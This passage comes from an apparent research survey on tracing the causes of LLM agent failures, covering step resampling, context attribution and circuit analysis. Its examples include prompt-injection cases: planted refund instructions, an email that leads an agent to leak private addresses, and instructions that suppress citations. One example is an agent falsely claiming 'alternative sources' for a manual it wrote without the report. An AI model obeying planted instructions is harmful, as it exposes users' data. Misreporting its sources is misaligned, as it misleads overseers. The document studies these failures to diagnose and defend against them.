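Zheng and colleagues also prompted much stronger commercial models, whose answers were more accurate than the small models' own. GPT-5.6 Terra named the exact step in 52 per cent of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39 per cent of the long ones. Judging by the scores, the test sets had 63 short and 28 long logs, so 39 per cent is 11 logs. This accuracy is about as good as that of the elaborate 2026 methods in the previous table, although those were tested on the whole benchmark.

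The activations in this study come from the model that reviews the log, so they can help choose a step but can't explain why the agent went wrong.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, propose a score that needs no labels at all. Developers usually give a model a final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The score for an action is proportional to

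log( π_trained(action) / π_reference(action) ),

where the two probabilities come from the model after and before that training. A low score means that training made the action less likely, so the step is suspect. Oh and colleagues report that this approaches the step-level accuracy of a method trained for the task. An analyst needs both versions of the model, which only some developers release.

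### Rerunning from a candidate step

An analyst can test a log reader's hypothesis about which step decided the outcome by resampling that step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that delete, replace or neutralise a step and then rerun the rest of the episode. Mahale rejects deletion because it puts the agent in a situation that would not arise in normal operation. Resampling avoids this because the same model produces the new action from the same input.

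*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) describes a method that replays whole episodes repeatedly and looks for statistical differences between the runs. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the method found the exact step in 41 per cent of long logs, more than any method that only read them. However, it had access to the correct answer and used about 432,000 tokens per log, 20 times as many as reading the whole log at once. Chen and colleagues rerun only from steps that a log reader has already proposed, which raised step-level accuracy from 30 to 33 per cent.

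*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a procedure for testing individual steps. The software keeps everything before step k unchanged, resamples the action at step k, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result. With 100 reruns, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Resampling every step of a 200-call episode 100 times would take 100 × (200 + 199 + … + 1), or about 2 million calls. Testing three candidates near the middle would take about 30,000. A log reader that produces a short list containing the deciding step therefore avoids most of the calls, even if its first choice is often wrong.

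A large effect does not prove that a step mattered, because when the analyst reruns from step k, the agent also makes every later decision again. If the important decision comes at step 10, rerunning from an irrelevant step 3 gives the agent a new chance at step 10 too. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect differs from zero by more than the margin of error. It is the last point at which deciding again could still save the run.

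Shah illustrates this with a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The decision is the point of commitment, because the refund follows from it almost automatically.

### Mahale's four-step chain

Mahale examines these measures on an artificial chain whose causes are known in advance. Steps 0 and 2 have no influence on the outcome. Step 1 is a retrieval that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieved value with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is

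y = 0.5 a₁ + 0.5 a₃,

where a₁ and a₃ are the values at steps 1 and 3. A random number u₃ between 0 and 1 decides whether step 3 copies, which it does when u₃ is below 0.9. In the recorded run, the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, u₃ was 0.770, and the outcome was 1.

Mahale compares three effects of changing a step. Measuring the total effect with fresh randomness means rerunning all later steps with new random numbers. Measuring the total effect with the original randomness also means rerunning them, but with the same random numbers as in the recorded run. Measuring the direct effect means keeping every later action as it was in that run.

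| Step | Role | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | None | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 changes nothing directly but leads to a new retrieval and a new tool call. The outcome then averages 0.5 instead of 1, an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval at step 1 gives the same average. If the redraw starts at step 2 or later, the retrieved value stays at 1 and only the tool call can change. The tool call copies the 1 nine times out of ten, so the outcome averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, an effect of −0.05. Mahale proves that steps 0 and 1 have equal effects on every possible run of this chain, as do steps 2 and 3, so more reruns would not help to distinguish the steps within each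 pair.

When the later steps keep their original randomness, redrawing step 0 doesn't change the retrieval or the tool call, so the effect is exactly 0. Redrawing the retrieval gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Since u₃ is still 0.770, the tool call copies whichever value comes up. The outcome is then 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5, and the effect is −0.50.

To find the direct effect of the retrieval, Mahale holds the tool call at 1. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5, averaging 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 of the total effect passes through the tool call. This calculation includes cases where the retrieval returns 0 and the tool call still does 1, which the chain would produce only one time in ten.

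The direct and indirect parts of a step's effect can have opposite signs. In Mahale's example, a retrieval directly supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. In one numerical case, the direct effect is −0.10 and the effect through the later step is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The indirect effect is then 133 per cent of the total, so the share of a step's influence that passes through later steps is not a sound basis for ranking steps.

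### When a decisive step scores zero

Keeping the original randomness removes the false signal from inert steps, but it can also hide the step that matters. Suppose u₃ had been 0.95, so that the tool call did 0 when the retrieval returned 1, and 1 when it returned 0. The outcome would be 0.5 either way, so redrawing the retrieval would have an effect of 0, even though the retrieval's direct effect has a size of 0.25.

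This happens whenever u₃ is 0.9 or more, which is one run in ten. Mahale's simulation of 20,000 runs gave a rate of 0.0974. Exact cancellation requires the retrieval and the tool call to have equal weight in the outcome, and it did not occur with any other weights Mahale tried. Even so, a score of zero on a single run doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant.

A step can also score zero because the agent always makes the same choice there. If step 3 copied the retrieval every time, redrawing it would never produce a different action. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differs from the original. If it never differs, resampling can't show whether the step mattered. The analyst can instead force a different action at that step, which is another of Shah's interventions.

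The analyst can still separate the steps with the fresh-randomness results by comparing neighbouring ones. The reruns from step k give the average outcome when the steps before k stay fixed. The change in that average from step k to step k + 1 is the contribution of the action at step k. Here are the averages for the recorded run and for a run in which the retrieval also returned 1 but the tool call did the opposite.

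| Average outcome | Recorded run | Run with the opposite tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After step 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After step 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After step 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After step 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The retrieval raised the average by 0.45 in both runs, even though its total effect with the original randomness is exactly 0 in the second run. The inert steps left the average unchanged. In the second run, the tool call then lowered the average by 0.45. The comparison doesn't need a record of random numbers, but it needs enough reruns to distinguish a change between two averages from noise.

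Credit is harder to divide when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah tests a case where the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn. The chance of a bad outcome starts at 9 per cent, rises to 30 per cent after the first mistake and reaches 100 per cent after the second. Comparing the chance before and after each mistake assigns 21 percentage points to the first and 70 to the second, although neither would have caused the failure alone.

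The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit, averages each step's contribution over both orders, so each step gets (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. Shah's estimates from reruns were 0.44 and 0.45. The method needs many more reruns as the number of steps grows, so it suits a short list of steps better than a whole episode.

### Using these measures on real agents

The evidence for these measures comes from artificial chains. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools that return the same result each time, and exclude real tools with side effects. Mahale has not run the method on a language model. Mahale fully specified an experiment to compare what monitoring software highlights with what actually caused an agent's decisions, but had no suitable live system to run it on.

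Keeping the original randomness is also harder with a language model than in a four-step chain. Once one action changes, later calls receive different text and assign different probabilities to the tokens. The usual sampler lists the tokens in a fixed order, gives each a slice of the range from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability, and picks the token whose slice contains a random number. If one token's probability changes, the slices after it shift, and the same random number may select a different token.

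Mahale measured how often two such samplers agreed when 18 per cent of the probability had moved to other tokens. With 32 possible tokens, they agreed up to 63 per cent of the time, but with a more realistic vocabulary of 100,000, agreement could fall to 0.4 per cent. A method called maximal coupling makes the two runs choose the same token as often as their probabilities allow, which was 82 per cent of the time at every vocabulary size. It requires one extra run of the model per step. Without it, reusing the original randomness may be almost the same as drawing fresh randomness.

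### Which call to open

Mahale ran Shah's rule on 60 runs of the chain, and it selected the tool call every time. In 52 of those runs, the retrieval had the largest total effect under the original randomness. Mahale treats both answers as defensible, because the point of commitment is where the outcome became settled, while the largest effect belongs to the step whose own action made the difference.

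The step that Shah's rule selects also depends on how reliably later steps follow earlier ones and on the number of reruns. The rule selects the tool call here because that call has a one-in-ten chance of going the other way. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, just as the refund agent always carries out its decision, the rule would select the retrieval. It would usually do the same with only 20 reruns per step, because the margin of error would be too wide to detect an effect of 0.05.

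An investigator who wants to know why the agent caused the outcome should look inside the retrieval call first, because the tool call would show little more than the model acting on what an earlier step had supplied. The tool call is the one to examine if the question is why the last safeguard failed, for example when that step was supposed to check the retrieved value.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* states: "What fails most is not what causes failure." Suppose, for example, that reruns of the CarMax search led to a correct answer 60 per cent of the time from the start or after step 1, 55 per cent after step 2 (the invented search box), and 20 per cent after step 3 (the click on the buying guide) or the scrolling that followed. These figures are hypothetical, but the small drop at step 2 is plausible because the failed search left the agent where it had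 been. The largest drop comes at step 3, so the investigator should open call 3, even though the obvious mistake is in call 2.

A drop can also come from outside the model, for example when a page fails to load after a sensible click. Shah's software can test this by replacing the tool's result while keeping the action. If the outcome recovers, no model call is worth examining internally.

The choice also depends on what the operator wants to fix. Call 2 may have had little effect on this episode, but if the same agent invents page elements in 50 of every 1,000 calls, the operator still has good reason to look inside call 2.

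## Finding which part of a call's input drove its output

Even a single call's input may be far too long for circuit tracing, because the usual limit on the number of features in a graph corresponds to about 75 tokens of text. The analyst therefore has to find the few sentences that the model's output depended on, which researchers call context attribution.

Most methods for finding which part of the input drove the output use the same measurement. The analyst gives the model some version of the input and computes how probable the recorded output is given that input. The model assigns a probability to each recorded token in turn, without generating new text, and the product of these is the probability of the whole output. Researchers use the natural logarithm of this number because it is easier to add and subtract. A log-probability of −9.0 means about 1 chance in 8,000, and −2.0 means about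 1 in 7.

### Revealing the history piece by piece

Qian and colleagues begin with large pieces of the history and then move to sentences. They divide the episode into components C_1, C_2 and so on, each containing exactly one observation or one action. They then reveal the components to the model in order and, after each one, score the action a_T that the agent actually took:

ψ_i = log p(a_T | C_1, …, C_i).

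The score for a component is the gain it produces when it appears:

g_i = ψ_i − ψ_(i−1).

In their example, an agent issued a refund when the customer only wanted an update on a parcel. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this.

| Component revealed | Log-probability of the refund | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | −9.0 | None |
| The customer's question | −8.5 | 0.5 |
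| Stored memory of earlier refunds | −2.0 | 6.5 |
| The agent's written thought | −1.8 | 0.2 |

The memory made the refund about 665 times more likely (e^6.5), so the analyst would look there next. The gains add up to 7.2, the total rise from −9.0 to −1.8. The instructions have no gain because there is no earlier score to compare theirs with.

This stage needs little computing even for a long history, because each input extends the previous one and the model can reuse its earlier work. The episode of 200 calls and 400,000 tokens would have about 400 components, and scoring a 500-token action after each would take about 400,000 + 400 × 500 = 600,000 tokens of processing. Deleting one component at a time would take about 80 million tokens, because the model has to reprocess everything after each deletion, an average of 200,000 tokens.

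### Deleting a sentence, then testing it alone

Qian and colleagues compute two scores for each sentence s in the component with the largest gain. Both scores use only the history up to and including that component, written C_≤i.

Drop(s) = log p(a_T | C_≤i) − log p(a_T | C_≤i without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a_T | s) − log p(a_T | C_≤i)

Drop is large when the action becomes much less likely without the sentence. Hold is close to zero or above when the sentence alone makes the action about as likely as the whole history does. The final score is Drop plus Hold.

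Suppose the refund's log-probability is −2.0 with the full memory, −7.0 without the sentence "Refund issued, customer gave five stars", and −4.0 with that sentence alone. Drop is then 5.0, Hold is −2.0, and the score, their sum, is 3.0. The full-memory term cancels because it appears in the two formulas with opposite signs. The score is therefore the log-probability with only the sentence minus the log-probability with everything except the sentence, or −4.0 − (−7.0) = 3.0.

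### Results on eight episodes and on larger benchmarks

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight episodes. They used the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both to generate the episodes and to do the scoring. They designed seven of the episodes and took the eighth from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The agent did something questionable in four of the eight.

One agent read an email containing planted instructions and sent private address data to an outsider. The email had the highest attribution score of any component, and the planted instruction had the highest score of any sentence. Another agent failed to find a report, wrote a training manual based on it anyway, and claimed to have found "alternative sources". The highest-scoring component was the user's request, which had described the report's findings. This gave a reason to doubt the agent's claim about its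 sources.

To compare the methods, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences marked by all five counted as correct. The top-ranked sentence was correct in 94 per cent of cases. The figure was 81 per cent for both leave-one-out, which uses deletion alone, and ContextCite, which deletes many random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results.

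These figures are all multiples of one-sixteenth, so they probably come from only 16 scored components, and the method's lead is 15 correct against 13. Even if the 16 were independent, 15 correct answers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 70 and nearly 100 per cent. The paper also lists a score of 0.023 for a gradient-based method, which is impossible with so few cases and probably a misprint. More importantly, the comparison covers only sentences in components that the first stage had chosen, so it doesn't show how often that stage chooses the wrong component.

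Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, computed the same kind of gain on 1,349 episodes. In each episode, language models had labelled the component mainly responsible for an action, and people had reviewed the labels. The component with the largest gain matched the label in 37 per cent of episodes overall, 62 per cent when the agent did what the user wanted, 34 per cent for unsafe actions and 15 per cent for refusals. Episodes where the agent did what the user wanted averaged fewer than seven components, so a random choice would have been right about one time in five. Leave-one-out matched the label in 37 per cent of those episodes, but in about 60 per cent of unsafe actions from two of the three sources.

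Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, tested the method on 1,041 questions about actions taken by GPT-4.1, such as which policy governed an action or where a value in it came from. They scored the actions with three small open models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The component with the largest gain was the right one in 26, 7 and 0.1 per cent of cases for the three models respectively, and the right one was among the top three in 57, 51 and 42 per cent. The increase from 0.1 to 42 per cent on the third model suggests that an uninformative component nearly always ranked first.

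The method was at a disadvantage in this test because it had to rely on stand-in models and made no use of the question. But an outside investigator of a closed model would face the same difficulty. Anyone using the gains should probably test sentences in several top components.

### Repeated facts and joint causes

Some of these errors follow from the method's logic. In an episode from Liu and colleagues, a customer asked an agent to copy an address from an old order. At step 12, a tool returned the address, which had the ZIP code 77242. The agent used the address to update another order at step 17 and wrote it into the customer's account at step 18.

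Suppose an analyst wants to know where the ZIP code in step 18 came from. When the history is revealed to the model in order, the code becomes much more likely at step 12, where it first appears. Step 17 repeats the code and so adds little. Leave-one-out could give both steps a score near zero, because deleting either copy leaves the other in place. Liu and colleagues' own system, which uses gradients, chose step 17. In 73 per cent of its errors on questions about where a value came from, it chose a later mention.

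Step 12 is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know where the information entered the episode. But an analyst preparing to trace a circuit needs to know which copy the model used to produce the output. That could be step 17, and gains cannot show whether it is, because they do not measure the effect of the later copy when the earlier one is absent.

Gains also depend on order when two facts are needed together. In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Neither sentence is enough by itself, so nearly all the gain would go to whichever comes second.

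Adding Drop and Hold handles these cases better than using either alone. Suppose the output has a log-probability of −1 when the model has the information it needs and −7 when it does not.

| Sentence | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only source, sufficient by itself | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One of two copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two facts needed together | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | −6 | −6 |

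Deleting a repeated sentence has as little effect as deleting an irrelevant one, and a fact that matters only in combination with another scores as low as an irrelevant sentence when tested alone. Adding the two scores ranks both the repeated sentence and the jointly needed fact above the irrelevant sentence, which may explain the method's small lead over leave-one-out. But Qian and colleagues calculate the sum only within components that had large gains, so the analyst may never test the second copy or the other fact if it is in a component with a small gain.

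### Attribution in long inputs

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for inputs of many thousands of words. The user chooses how many passages to find, say five. The software divides the text into a few large groups, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring and splits those in half. It repeats this until each group is a single passage. With 4,000 passages, this takes about ten rounds of at most ten groups each.

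TracLLM runs this search three times, scoring each group by testing it alone, by deleting it, or by computing its Shapley value. For the Shapley value, it adds the groups in different orders and averages only the largest fifth of each group's contributions, because a fact that matters only in combination with others contributes nothing in many of the orders. Each search returns its highest-scoring passages, and a passage's final score is the highest it received in any search.

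To test it, Wang and colleagues planted the same malicious instruction five times in documents averaging about 11,000 words. The instruction made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give a wrong answer, and each method had to find the five passages responsible. The researchers knew which passages these were because they had planted them, so they did not need people to guess the cause. The table shows the results on MuSiQue, one of their datasets.

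| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

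Leave-one-out did badly because four copies of the instruction remained after each deletion. Testing each passage alone was as accurate as TracLLM and about 100 times faster, since every copy worked by itself. In another test, the attack needed two different texts together. Testing passages alone found 14 per cent of those texts, while TracLLM found 95 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also checked the results by removing the five passages TracLLM had identified. With three copies of the instruction in each document, this reduced the attack's success rate from 77 per cent to 3 per cent. This is stronger evidence than agreement with human readers, although a planted command is probably easier to find than the ordinary text that leads an agent to click the wrong link.

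The TracLLM paper's analysis implies that the number of tokens the method processes grows in proportion to input length. If running time grew the same way, an input of 100,000 tokens would take about 45 minutes on the same hardware, which is acceptable for one chosen call but too slow for every call in an episode.

Asking a model to cite its sources has another weakness in security investigations, because an attacker can plant instructions that interfere with the citations. GPT-4o did about as well as TracLLM at finding planted false facts in one dataset, with a precision of 0.88. When Wang and colleagues added instructions such as "Do not cite this passage" to the false texts, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.50.

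Methods that read the model's internals need fewer runs. A single pass produces all the attention weights from one output token back to the input, and their number grows only in proportion to the input's length. One backward pass estimates the output's sensitivity to every input token using gradients. Plain gradients did very badly in Wang and colleagues' test, but Liu and colleagues got much better results by asking a narrower question.

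An action usually contains several decisions with different sources. When an airline agent cancels a booking, the choice to cancel may come from the policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from an earlier message. Liu and colleagues therefore give the model two options, the recorded action and an alternative without the part in question. They measure how strongly the model prefers the recorded action, averaging over both orders of the options to remove label bias, and compute the gradient of that preference. They then give more weight to tokens that resemble words in the auditor's question.

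This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or 2 to 3 seconds per question. The top choice was right in 38 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 32 to 45 per cent for leave-one-out. Three small models together, with a fourth to settle disagreements, reached 64 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 60 per cent just by reading the log. The small models were much better than Sonnet at finding the policy behind an action (86 against 54 per cent) and much worse at finding where a value came from (37 against 68 per cent).

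In the CarMax episode, an analyst could compare typing into the invented search box with clicking "Shop". The result would show which text pushed the model towards the wrong choice rather than the valid one, and would leave out text that made both more likely, such as the instruction to choose an action.

### When an earlier call wrote the passage

Often the most influential passage is something the model wrote itself. If the reasoning in a call's output says "the customer expects a refund" and the action follows from that, direct attribution leads back to the reasoning and stops there. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence further back. The nodes in their graphs are pieces of text, not features inside the model. For each generated sentence, they measure the influence of everything before it, set negative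 values to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. With these numbers in a matrix A, the total influence through all paths is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹,

which is equivalent to the formula for pruning circuit graphs.

Suppose a final answer depends 0.2 on the first sentence of the prompt and 0.8 on a line of reasoning, which depends equally on the first and second sentences. The first sentence's total influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the second's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Direct attribution to the prompt would miss the second sentence. On maths problems, tracing influence through the reasoning spread the attribution more evenly over the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons. The method discards negative influence, so it can't show that a piece of text made an output less likely.

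The same thing happens between calls. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Direct attribution points to the latest tool result, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from an earlier message, in which the agent had worked out that the customer was eligible from the customer's health reason and an insurance field in a much earlier tool result.

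Tokengeist searches backwards from the claim. It scores the sentences in all earlier turns, gives each turn the score of its best sentence and keeps the top three turns. What happens next depends on who wrote the turn:

- If a user or the system's developer wrote it, the search stops there.
- If it is a tool result, the search moves to the call that requested the tool run.
- If the model wrote it, the search attributes that turn to the text before it.

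The search goes back at most eight levels. A final step removes links much weaker than the strongest one from the same turn.

Tang and colleagues tested direct attribution and recursive search on thousands of claims from agent conversations, using small open models to do the attribution. Direct attribution found between 11 and 38 per cent of the original sources, and the recursive search found 82 to 94 per cent. On the longer conversations, just linking each tool result to the call that requested it added at most 4 percentage points, while the full recursion added between 33 and 71.

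The search identified original sources more accurately than the intermediate calls, so an analyst can trust the sources more. On the longer conversations, the F1 score for individual links was between 40 and 63 per cent for the two better attribution methods with the main test models. Language models produced the reference answers, although people checked a sample and settled some disagreements.

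In the CarMax search, the final answer was based on a photograph of a 2021 car. Tracing the tool results back from the photograph would lead to call 4, which scrolled the page, and then to call 3, which opened the buying guide. Call 3 may have done so partly because of the error message from step 2. If so, the trace would continue to call 2, where the agent invented the search box. Reaching call 2 this way would not show that it determined the outcome, which only reruns can test.

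Each time the analyst moves back to an earlier call, they need that call's exact input. Tokengeist uses the whole preceding conversation instead, which may differ from what the model received if the harness trimmed it. When a harness replaces old steps with a summary, the call that wrote the summary becomes part of the chain, and the summary may have left out the sentence that mattered.

### Checking that a shorter input still works

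After finding the influential passage, the analyst still has to build an input short enough for circuit tracing, perhaps from the task, the list of actions and the chosen passage, and score the recorded action on it. If the action's log-probability is −1.8 on the full input and −2.1 on the short one, the action is still about three-quarters as likely, and the short input probably contains most of what mattered. If it falls to −6.0, something important is missing.

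The model may compute the output differently on the shortened input even if it assigns the output a similar probability. For example, the full input may contain two copies of a fact, and the model may have relied on the second, while the shortened input keeps only the first. Comparing activations at the output token on both inputs would help check for this. None of these attribution studies traces a circuit on the shortened input, so this step of the staged search remains a proposal.

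## Circuit analysis of single agent decisions: what it has found

After the earlier stages identify a call and the text that mattered, the last stage is to explain how the model turned that text into its output. Few researchers have tried this on an agent's real mistakes. In the CarMax study, Aghzal and colleagues used most of the standard tools on one kind of mistake, in which the model makes up a page element. They could often predict when this would happen, and usually prevent it, but they could not explain why it happened. Researchers have made more progress on simpler decisions, such as whether to call a tool.

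### Made-up elements on live websites

Aghzal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites, with at most ten steps per task. In 32.6 per cent of the 2,071 actions across 300 episodes, the model named a page element that was not on its list. In earlier work, larger frontier models also made up page elements when they could only click, scroll, type and hover.

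The elements the model made up were most often called "Search", "Explore" or "Find". To see when the model settled on these words, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. When the model was about to make up an element, layers 21 to 27 converged on these general words. At layer 24 the prediction was often the Chinese word for "search", which gave way to the English word in later layers. Before valid actions, layers 21 to 27 converged on words from the page. This suggests that when the model made up an element, it had settled on a general kind of action but had not tied it to the page.

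### Predicting the mistake and steering away from it

The researchers trained probes at three points in each call. The first was the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The second was the start of the selector, the part of an action that identifies the page element. The third was the start of the selector's value, where the model writes words such as "Search make, model, or keyword". They trained the probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other episodes. A probe on layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, and the probes at the two later points did better.

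Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has already committed to a made-up element before it writes anything. A weaker reading is that some pages and tasks make the mistake more likely, and the probe has learned to recognise them. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a study of how models choose tools, where a separate text encoder given only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as the model's activations did.

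Steering can help to distinguish these readings, because it changes the activations and leaves the page alone. Aghzal and colleagues turned the probe's weights w into a direction

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖,

where σ is the standard deviation of each number in the activation. The result has length 1 and points towards valid actions. They then added αv to the activation, where α sets the strength. A mistake counted as fixed if the new action was on the list, and a valid action as broken if the new one was not.

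| Strength α | Start of selector, layer 17: fixed | Broken | End of prompt, layer 18: fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| 20 | 76% | 3% | 37% | 2% |
| 40 | 85% | 7% | 42% | 11% |
| 60 | 49% | 30% | 29% | 30% |
| 80 | 0% | 97% | 0% | 100% |

The direction clearly affects what the model writes. It works much better at the start of the selector than at the end of the prompt, so the model had probably only partly settled its choice before it began to write.

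Judging by the percentages, the researchers tested steering on 41 mistakes and about 130 valid actions. Steering fixed 35 of the 41 mistakes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 72 and 93 per cent. That result came from the best of 30 settings, so it may be slightly too high. An action counted as fixed if it was on the list, so it could still be the wrong link.

The benefit also depends on how often the agent makes the mistake. In 1,000 actions like those in the study, 326 would name a made-up element. Steering every action at the best setting would fix about 278 of these and break about 47 valid actions, leaving about 95 mistakes. If only 50 actions in 1,000 were mistaken, the same steering would fix 43 and break 67, so the agent would make more mistakes than it would without steering.

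A small change to the prompt weakened the method considerably. The original harness listed the actions in JSON, a standard format for structured data. When the researchers switched to a numbered list but kept the same tasks and selectors, the probes became much less accurate. At the best setting, steering fixed 58 per cent of mistakes, down from 85, and still broke 7 per cent of valid actions. The direction therefore reflects the format of the list as well as the mistake, and an operator who edits the prompt would have to test the probe again.

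### Looking for the components responsible

A direction that changes the output doesn't show which parts of the model produce the mistake. To find those parts, Aghzal and colleagues took valid actions and disturbed one component at a time at the start of the selector's value. They multiplied each MLP's output by ten, and separately added noise to each attention head. Disturbing most components had little effect. Some disturbances made the model write an invalid selector, but these differed from its natural mistakes, which are well-formed names for elements that don't exist. For example, amplifying the MLP at layer 15 turned one valid name into "VA R-1000000000…".

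The researchers then strengthened groups of attention heads and weakened groups of MLPs at the same time. They did this because earlier work had traced some made-up statements to MLPs outweighing the heads, which carry information from the prompt. The best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9 per cent of the mistakes and broke 2.4 per cent of the valid actions. Most of the roughly 40 combinations broke a larger share of valid actions than the share of mistakes they fixed.

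The gap between 85 and 8.9 per cent is partly due to a difference in position. Steering at the start of the selector's value, where the component tests took place, fixed at most 46 per cent of mistakes. One would expect the remaining gap if many components each contribute a little. The residual stream adds up their outputs, so steering can shift the total in one step, whereas turning off five of fifty equal contributors would remove only a tenth of it.

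### Looking for the text responsible

The researchers also tested which part of the prompt led the model to write "Search". They added noise to one passage at a time and measured the probability of that word. The probability was 0.67 or 0.68 with noise in the task description or at the start of the selector. It fell to 0.33 with noise in the list of actions, so the made-up word depended on that list even though the list did not include it.

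They next restored the original activations, one layer and one token at a time, to see which ones recovered the lost probability. The largest recovery was 0.36, at layer 27, compared with less than 0.02 for the other two passages. But layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers. Restoring the activation there, just before the output, would bring back the original answer wherever the model had computed it, so this recovery is probably weak evidence of where that happened. Restoring a single attention or MLP output recovered less than 0.08 at best.

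Knowing that the list of page elements matters also doesn't tell researchers which of its properties matters. The cause could be its length, its order, a missing search box or a link that resembles one. In simpler experiments, if a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", researchers can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and check that the answer becomes "Rome". A list of page elements has no equivalent word to replace.

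The text the model relied on also varied between calls. When the researchers corrupted the list before valid actions, the model changed its choice only if the list was the sole source of the selector value. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value and could copy it from its own history. An analyst who tested only those steps might wrongly conclude that the list was unimportant.

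### Three assumptions that agents strain

Aghzal and colleagues argue that circuit analysis has succeeded mostly on tasks that meet three conditions. The first is that the behaviour has a local cause, so a few components and a few input tokens account for it. For example, to study how a model makes verbs agree with subjects, a researcher can compare "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The key to the cabinet is" and look for the attention heads that attend to the subject.

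A second requirement for circuit analysis is a stable baseline. Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled way, but an agent's valid and mistaken actions usually come from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen and running it again. The model then chose a made-up element in only 38 per cent of cases, and in the rest it picked another valid action. The paired runs also diverged: one step later, the model chose the same element in both runs in 28 per cent of cases, and a measure of word overlap between their pages had fallen from 1 to 0.52.

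The third condition is a closed system, in which everything that determines the result happens inside the model. A website can change between two visits, so identical computations in the model can lead to different outcomes. The earlier version of the study lists all three conditions, but the later version lists only the first two.

The distinction between surface-level and trajectory-level failures depends on these conditions. A surface-level failure, such as a missing bracket, may still have a local cause, though the agent's changing input and environment make it harder to study than a sentence about keys. In a trajectory-level failure, the agent may misjudge what is possible and pursue a plan that looks sensible but cannot work, or it may drift from its goal over many steps. Aghzal and colleagues argue that trajectory-level failures violate all three conditions. They acknowledge that some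 failures fall between the two types. Their own example seems to be one, since the model followed an unsuitable plan but the error appears in its output.

Searching in stages avoids some of the difficulty. The analyst holds the recorded input of one call fixed, so the website can't change during the analysis, and it doesn't matter if two episodes later diverge. When deleting one action does lead the model to make up an element, the two versions of that first call form a usable pair. This approach doesn't explain the whole episode, and causes spread over several steps need separate treatment. The missing local cause remains a problem even within one call.

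### Whether to call a tool

The clearest mechanism so far is for a narrower decision, whether a model calls a tool or answers in text. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this mainly in Qwen3-8B. That model opens every tool call with a special marker, so the decision depends on whether the marker is the most likely first token.

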